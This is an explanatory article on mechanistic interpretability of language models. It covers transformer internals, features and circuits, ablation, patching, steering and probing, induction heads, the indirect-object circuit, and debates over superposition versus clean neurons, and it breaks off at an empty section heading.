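# Mapping features and circuits inside large language models, and what the maps say about model self-knowledge

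## What is inside a language model that can be mapped?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody has written down what those weights do. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these weights, and of the numbers the network computes with them as it processes text, to explain how it produces its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this goal to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks learn units that encode recognisable properties of their inputs.

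Language models also produce fluent statements about themselves. When asked how it added two numbers, a model will describe a procedure, but the network may not have followed it. Researchers can check the description against a map of the model's internals.

### From a prompt to a prediction

A capable model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which differ in detail but process the prompt in broadly the same way.

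The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the four words is one token. A lookup table, the embedding, replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

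Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 such layers.

Attention moves information between positions. A block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At the position of "in", a head multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix to get a query vector q. At "in" and at every earlier position it computes a key vector k and a value vector in the same way, with other matrices. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The formula

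softmax(q·k / √d)

turns these scores into weights, where d is the length of the vectors and softmax is a function that makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "in". If the key at "Colosseum" matches the query best, information about the landmark ends up at the last position, where the model has to produce the next word. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices settle which position the head copies from, while the value and output matrices settle what it copies. Researchers can therefore study the two separately.

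The MLP block works on each position alone:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual-stream vector, W₁ expands it into a longer list (commonly four times as long), σ is a simple nonlinear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, W₂ maps the list back to the original length, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Each entry in the long list is a neuron. Several studies have found that MLP blocks recall facts, so in the example, MLPs at "Colosseum" plausibly add something like "located in Rome", and a later attention head carries it to the end of the prompt.

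Because every block adds its output, the vector at the end of the last layer is a plain sum:

h_final = h₀ + Σ (attention output + MLP output)

with h₀ the embedding and the sum running over all layers. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) This is what makes it possible to ask how much a single head contributed to an answer. The terms are not independent, though. Each block computes its output from everything that earlier blocks added, so deleting an early term changes the later ones as well.

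Finally, the model multiplies the last position's vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "Rome" has the highest. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding. It can learn only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack", so anything more depends on the layers.

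### Features and circuits

An activation is the set of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. Interpreting it one neuron at a time often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They proposed a different unit, the feature, which corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. The case against interpreting single entries is even stronger for the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and every matrix that touches it without changing the model's outputs. In theory, then, no entry has a meaning of its own. In practice some entries do stand out, which a 2023 article on *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the AI company Anthropic's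 site for this research, provisionally attributes to the optimiser used in training. The leading explanation for neurons with mixed meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Three-number vectors are enough to show how a direction works. Suppose the feature "landmark in Italy" has the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, and the model computes the activation h = (5, 5, 2). The dot product reads the feature:

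h·v = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 7

The activation (4, −3, 2) has entries of similar size, yet its dot product with v is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent. To remove the feature from h, multiply v by the reading and subtract the result, which is called the projection of h onto v:

h − 7v = (5, 5, 2) − (4.2, 5.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2)

The new vector's reading along v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Removing the v component doesn't affect features at right angles to v, but it does affect features that overlap with it. For example, the reading along w = (0, 0.6, 0.8) drops from 4.6 to 1.24. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so a great many directions can be almost at right angles, and the unintended change is usually smaller than in this three-dimensional example, though rarely zero.

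Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it gives a good reading of a concept and also causally influences how the model expresses that concept. They note that some concepts seem to lie along curves or across several dimensions, and they treat a single straight direction as an approximation that holds in some settings.

A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example of a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Real circuits are much messier. Some researchers look for the components behind a skill across a set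 of prompts, while others trace a single prompt and draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to the output.

### Changing an activation to see what it does

To find out whether a component or a feature matters, researchers change it while the model runs and watch the output.

Ablation removes it. Zero ablation replaces an activation a with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning to the network. Directional ablation is the subtraction from the worked example:

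h′ = h − (h·v)v, with v scaled to length one

All of these methods are imprecise when the target carries several kinds of information at once. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode that the text is English, which landmark it names, and that the sentence gives a location. If removing a whole activation makes the model answer wrongly, the loss of any one of these could be the cause.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt B and saves its activations, then runs it on a target prompt A and overwrites one of them, at layer ℓ and position t:

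h(ℓ, t; A) ← h(ℓ, t; B)

The later layers compute as usual from the altered value. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the target. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activation was enough to produce the source's answer in the target's context. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, whereas patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where it handles the language of the text.

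A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the patched component may still be part of the circuit. *PatchLens* is too quick to conclude that the relevant information sits elsewhere. In the Nobel circuit, restoring only the head's output, the copy of "Nobel", in a run on random words does not bring back the answer, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". But corrupting the head's output in a run on the real phrase does break the answer. Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. The second test can also miss a component, because in some models backup heads take over when an important head is ablated. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of what the component normally contributes.

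Steering adds something to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A common recipe for v is a difference of means:

v = mean(h | texts with the concept) − mean(h | texts without it)

In the three-number example, adding 3v raises the reading from 7 to 10. Researchers have built such vectors for refusal from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, and used them to make the model refuse more or less often. The result depends on which texts are averaged to build the vector. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that a model might keep separate directions for cats as animals, as pets and as metaphors. A vector built from one kind of text would then miss the others. A large α may also push activations into a range the network never reaches without steering. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation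 of the mechanism, since the added vector may disturb several features at once.

### Encoding, using and reporting

Much of the evidence about model internals comes from observing activations without changing them. The researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a probe can do well even if the model does not use the property, because the probe is a second network, trained afterwards, and the model's predictions never pass through it. For example, a probe might detect from the activation at "Colosseum" that the word starts with a capital letter, but the model may not use that fact to produce the answer "Rome".

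Experiments support this worry. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help the model with its task. Probes sometimes learned to predict the property from the model's activations anyway. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, projected out the directions the probes had found, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. High probe accuracy did not reliably correspond to a large drop in performance. But when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's activations, the model got better at sentences that test agreement. So probes sometimes find information the model uses, but their accuracy alone is not enough to determine when they have.

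Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on one feature. They wrote template film reviews with positive or negative adjectives and used five methods, including the difference of means, to find a sentiment direction. The five directions were similar. To test whether they represented sentiment, the researchers took tokens from ordinary web text that had extreme values along each direction in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and had GPT-4 label their sentiment. The labels matched the directions for 78% to 89% of tokens, depending on the method.

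The researchers then tested the direction's causal effect in a different model, Pythia-1.4b. They took paired phrases of opposite sentiment from real film reviews and swapped only the part of the activation that lay along the direction. At the best layer, swapping along the difference-of-means direction reversed the model's classification in 17.4% of cases, against 0.6% for a random direction. Swapping along a direction optimised for this effect on the template reviews reversed it in 53.5%. So an average over examples can find a real feature and still capture only part of what the model uses. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews, and ablating it at commas alone accounted for nearly half of that loss. The model had been gathering the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation mark after it.

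A model encodes X if a probe can recover X from its activations and controls rule out that the probe merely memorised its training data. It uses X if changing that encoding changes the output as one would expect from a change in X.

A correct answer is not enough to show that a model can report its own internal state. A model that has just written "Rome" can truthfully state that Rome was the answer it had in mind by reading the word in the text, as any outsider could. The statement is evidence about the model's internals only if it depends on the internal state by a route other than the text. One way to test this is to alter the state while leaving the text unchanged, and see whether the report changes. Another is to check whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than an outside observer can, an advantage researchers call privileged access. Barez and colleagues judge the evidence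 for privileged access to be mixed. They consider it possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but far from reliable.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, presents evidence that a model can report only a small share of its internal representations. If this holds up, finding an active feature in a model does not show that the model can report it.

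### The order in which the methods appeared

Probing classifiers spread through language research from about 2015. Circuit analysis began with image networks in March 2020, and the logit lens and early uses of activation patching on language models appeared the same year. Researchers applied circuit analysis to transformers in December 2021. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, followed in 2022. Activation steering and sparse autoencoders for language models appeared in 2023, transcoders in 2024, and attribution graphs built on cross-layer transcoders in 2025. Concept injection came after attribution graphs, and the Jacobian lens appeared in 2026.

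## How did circuit research begin, and what were the first circuits found in language models?

Circuit research began with image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims, all of which they called speculative. The first was that features, understood as directions in activation space, are the basic units of neural networks. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

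One of their main examples was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit responds to curves at one orientation, and together the units cover all orientations. Most of their input comes from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Between an early detector and a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of a curve, so the later unit becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along that shape. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. To test this explanation, the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow it, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

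The evidence for universality was much weaker. Curve detectors appeared in four well-known image architectures, but Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal. They also knew that some neurons, such as the one that responded to both cats and cars, did not represent a single concept.

### Splitting an attention head in two

Image networks of that kind have nothing like an attention head, so language models needed a new approach. Elhage and colleagues simplified the problem by training transformers with one or two layers and no MLP blocks. They then wrote the two jobs of a head as separate matrices, QK for where it attends and OV for what it copies. Let x_i be the residual-stream vector at position i. The head's attention score from position i to an earlier position j is

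score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

and the vector it adds at position i is

Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

Here A_ij is the attention weight that the softmax produces from the scores.

In a one-layer model, x is just the embedding of a token, so multiplying these matrices by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two tables indexed by vocabulary entries. The QK table gives a score for each pair of current token and earlier token. The OV table gives the effect of each earlier token on the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, but the largest are easy to interpret. Most of these reflect copying, and by one summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were largely copying heads.

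The tables also explained some odd errors. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV table depends on the attended token "keep" and the candidate next token, but not on whether the current token is "in" or "at".

### An induction head, token by token

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The main use of this that Elhage and colleagues found was completing repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A", the model predicts "B". The head that makes this prediction is called an induction head, and it depends on another head in the layer below.

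Suppose a model reads the text "The Dursleys smiled. The Durs", where "Dursleys" consists of the tokens "Durs" and "leys" and we ignore the full stop. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Durs" forms a query for positions whose preceding token was "Durs".

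| Position | Token | Copied in by the previous-token head | Matches the final query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | nothing | no |
| 2 | Durs | The | no |
| 3 | leys | Durs | yes |
| 4 | smiled | leys | no |
| 5 | The | smiled | no |
| 6 | Durs | The | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 3. Its OV part copies the token there, "leys", and raises that token's logit.

The algebra shows why the match lands one position after the earlier "Durs". Write e_j for the embedding at position j, and suppose the previous-token head attends only to j − 1. The residual stream at j after the first layer is then

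x_j = e_j + W_OV^prev e_(j−1)

and, leaving aside what the first layer added at position i, the induction head's score is

e_iᵀ W_QK x_j = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev e_(j−1)

The last term compares the current token with the token before j. In a trained induction head, this term is large when the two tokens are the same. A one-layer model has no earlier head to supply the term, and no induction heads form there.

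The algorithm should work for any tokens, including ones that never occur together in real text. Elhage and colleagues checked this with random token sequences repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right positions. However, a software bug had distorted their diagram of the connections between heads. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. GPT-2 appears to produce the same behaviour in another way, with an earlier head copying the position of the previous "Durs" and the induction head shifting that position forward by one.

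### Do induction heads explain learning from context?

Language models get better at predicting a text as they get further into it, an ability known as in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most of this ability in models of every size. They couldn't trace the weights of large models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. When a token recurs, the head must attend to the token that followed it last time and raise that token's logit.

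They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley".

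Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because they share a cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture to let each key mix in the key from the previous position, which makes induction possible with a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The best evidence came from ablating, or removing, the induction heads in small attention-only models, which eliminated almost all in-context learning.

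Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads perform most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones. They had no ablations for the series of models that went up to 13 billion parameters. They also had only about 15 snapshots from each of those training runs, compared with 200 for the small models, so the coincidence in timing is less convincing. Some heads in the 40-layer model passed the induction test and also helped with translation or matched abstract patterns. These examples make a broader role plausible, but they don't establish how much of in-context learning such heads perform. Other heads that depend on earlier layers may form during the same period of training, and these might matter more in a large model.

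Later work supplied some of the missing ablations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on synthetic sequences. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance. The largest model stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models. This is causal evidence in bigger models with MLPs, but it covers only one artificial task, not in-context learning in general.

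### Finding the indirect object

The best-known early circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, does this. On prompts generated from 15 templates, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own run of the task, so accuracy evidently depends on the prompts or the scoring.

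Ordinary activation patching was too blunt for this search, because a change to one head also affects every later head that reads its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which tests the direct connection from a head h to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original again with every attention head frozen at its original value, except h, which gets its value from the other prompt. Let the MLPs recompute, and record what now reaches the receiver.
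3. Run the original once more with only the receiver changed to the recorded value, and measure the drop in the logit difference.

They first looked for the heads that directly affected the final logits, then for the earlier heads that affected those, and so on back through the network. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
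| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give a similar signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
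| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Some of these roles have good support. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the OV part of the name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Other roles were surprising. The induction heads here seem to pass on the position of the first "John" rather than predict a next token. To separate the effects of position and identity, the researchers patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from altered prompts. Replacing the repeated name's identity with a random one lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position signal while keeping the name the same lowered it to −0.99, which means the wrong name had the higher logit.

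### How good was the explanation?

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when the activations of all heads outside the circuit are replaced with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the full model's score, F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. For comparison, the researchers also built a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. It had about half as many heads, yet its gap was only 0.1. A circuit can therefore closely match the model's score while omitting parts that matter.

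Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so that

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small. It was small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst possible set, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Something in the model was compensating in ways their circuit lacked. The simpler circuit did about equally badly under this search, although random sets already exposed its gaps.

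A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v along with K gives a noticeably different result from removing K alone. All heads passed this test, but the threshold was low, and some changed the result by as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" in 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When they added another mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

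The explanation also leaves out the MLPs. With all of them after the first layer removed, the model could no longer do the task, and nobody had worked out what they contributed. A brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, showed a similarly small set of heads acting on the output, but some did not attend to the two names.

### The backup heads

The researchers discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though path patching had shown that the name movers had the largest positive effect on the answer. Other heads that had contributed little before had begun to copy the name, and the effect of one negative head had become positive.

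Ablation alone would have made the name movers seem hardly to matter. Likewise, when two circuits each suffice for a task, removing either one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Conversely, some heads, including the eight backup heads, look important after an ablation but do very little when the model runs normally.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout, so researchers can't assume the problem is limited to GPT-2.

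### Automating the search

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work. Arthur Conmy, one of its discoverers, and his colleagues automated part of that work with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). People still choose the task, the prompts and the measure of success. ACDC then represents the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs and whose edges carry information between them.

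ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the activation passing along that edge with the corresponding one from a corrupted prompt, then compares the model's output with the original, usually by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit with fewer irrelevant edges, but it may also remove real parts of the circuit.

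One test was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The ACDC algorithm kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, credits the algorithm with rediscovering complete circuits for this task and for identifying indirect objects. Conmy and colleagues claimed only that it recovered most of the circuits they compared it with.

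Agreement with earlier circuits is also an imperfect standard, because Wang and colleagues reported many gaps in theirs. Redundancy causes problems too, since if two edges carry the same information, the algorithm may delete whichever it reaches first, and more than one circuit can pass the same tests. By 2026 the indirect-object circuit was also less useful as a benchmark because AI systems had learned about it, so an AI agent that names the right heads may be recalling them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to the published work, which it wrongly attributes to Anthropic.

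### Where does a model keep a fact?

Another line of work asked where models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method they called causal tracing. It needs three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle". The first run is normal. In the second, random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" makes the model lose the answer. The third has the same noise, but the researchers restore one activation to its value from the normal run. The size of the effect is

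P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

In GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect, and MLPs accounted for most of it. The researchers took this to mean that the MLPs there retrieve the fact. They then made a small, targeted change to the weights of one such MLP, which led the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, including in sentences worded differently from the one used for the edit.

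*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared, fact by fact, how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The two were essentially unrelated. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, so a successful edit did not confirm that tracing had found where the fact was stored. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. The paper also tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one variant, the tracing result had some relation to success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

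The tracing measurements are still valid. Restoring an activation shows that it carries enough information to bring back the answer in a damaged run. An edit has to change weights so that a new answer overrides the old one. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, changes at many layers can do that. Successful editing is therefore poor evidence that a fact was stored in the edited layer.

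## Can single neurons be understood?

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Other neurons in the same network seemed much closer to having a single function. *Curve Detectors*, an article from the same research project, examined the curve neurons at weak as well as strong activations and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. But there were enough polysemantic neurons to block circuit analysis, because knowing that one neuron excites another is of little use if nobody can tell what either detects.

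Neurons in language models seemed harder to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, describes a neuron that was active in academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers also scored neurons on a 14-point rubric and considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

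In the same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They applied a three-step method to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons:

1. GPT-4 reads short texts marked with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a brief explanation, such as "references to Christmas".
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and a text, and estimates how active the neuron would be at each token.
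3. The score measures how closely these estimates rise and fall with the real activations.

Nick Cammarata, who started the project, writes in his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. However, a neuron may score low because it responds to a mix of unrelated things, because GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation of a neuron that has a clear one, or because GPT-4 made bad estimates from a good explanation.

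### Superposition in a toy network

Why would training produce a neuron for both cats and cars? The most influential answer came from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which studied a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each the strength of one feature. The network has to squeeze them into m hidden neurons, with m smaller than n, and then restore the original list:

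h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned constant for each feature. Column i of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training minimises the loss

L = average over inputs of Σ_i I_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

With m neurons, the network can store m features at right angles and restore them perfectly, but it loses all the others. It can also store more than m features in overlapping directions, with some errors. Which works better depends on the features' sparsity, meaning how rarely each one is present.

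Take five equally important features and two neurons. Let the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each with length one, and set b to zero. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the others have cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Before the ReLU, the network computes these values:

| Features present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
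| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If only feature 1 is present, the ReLU removes the two negative values, but small false readings remain for features 2 and 5. This error is called interference. It gets much worse when features 1 and 3 are both present, because the strongest reading is then for feature 2, which is absent.

Rare features seldom collide like this. If each feature is present 5% of the time, always at strength one and independently of the rest, the pentagon's average loss is about 0.06, compared with about 0.14 for storing two features perfectly and guessing the average for the other three. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's loss rises to 1.18, and storing only two features works better, with a loss of 0.75. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a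 larger version with 400 features and 30 neurons, where sparsity has the same role.

If feature 1 in the pentagon points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.81 for both feature 3 and feature 4. These features need not have anything in common. They share a neuron because the network has more features than neurons and these features rarely appear together.

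If real networks work like this, studying them one neuron at a time won't work, because the mixture of features in each neuron is close to arbitrary. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which look for features as directions across many neurons. But the toy model shows only that superposition helps under certain conditions, not that it produced the cat and car neuron or is common in large models. The toy network's hidden layer is also linear, so one could rotate the whole pentagon without changing the output. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which can favor features that line up with neurons.

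### The cat and car neuron, reconsidered

Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and helped persuade the field that superposition occurs. In October 2026 he argued that he and others had misread the evidence. By then he worked at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products.

Cammarata now describes the neuron as detecting a V shape, which pointed cat faces and the fronts of cars share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and notes that rounded shapes push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction. People can find something in common among almost any set of pictures, so a unifying description is easy to produce. This one is more credible because it covers images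 that "cats and cars" leaves out. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

Cammarata also reexamined a circuit from *Zoom In* in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit whose structure suggests this kind of storage.

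Cammarata explains most neurons that look polysemantic by "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might find the mixture arbitrary. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali led him to "pr" as well.

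Superposition predicts that a smaller network will put more unrelated features into each neuron, while recursive generalization predicts that its neurons will represent broader concepts. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts rather than more unrelated features. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds. His networks used architectural improvements, developed since InceptionV1, that help deep layers learn. With InceptionV1's training data and model size, these improvements made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had previously found almost none that were. He attributes the earlier result to weak tools and an architecture that overloaded the later layers.

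The retrained networks are better evidence than the new description of one neuron because they allow a controlled comparison, but clean neurons may still coexist with features that are harder to see. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an experiment that raised this concern, in which Anthropic tried a different nonlinear function in language models. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, but the change may have hidden other features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the original network and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. That result fits either theory, since a neuron that responds to several related things can also be split.

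### Neurons with two poles

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audit counts neuron poles, which need some explanation. In many recent models, a neuron takes two readings of the residual-stream vector h and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g·h is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u·h is 2 and about −5.7 when u·h is −2. The neuron can therefore have a strong positive or a strong negative activation, and each sign can have its own meaning.

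Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. The jobs can be very specific. For example, one neuron tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative.

### Testing the descriptions

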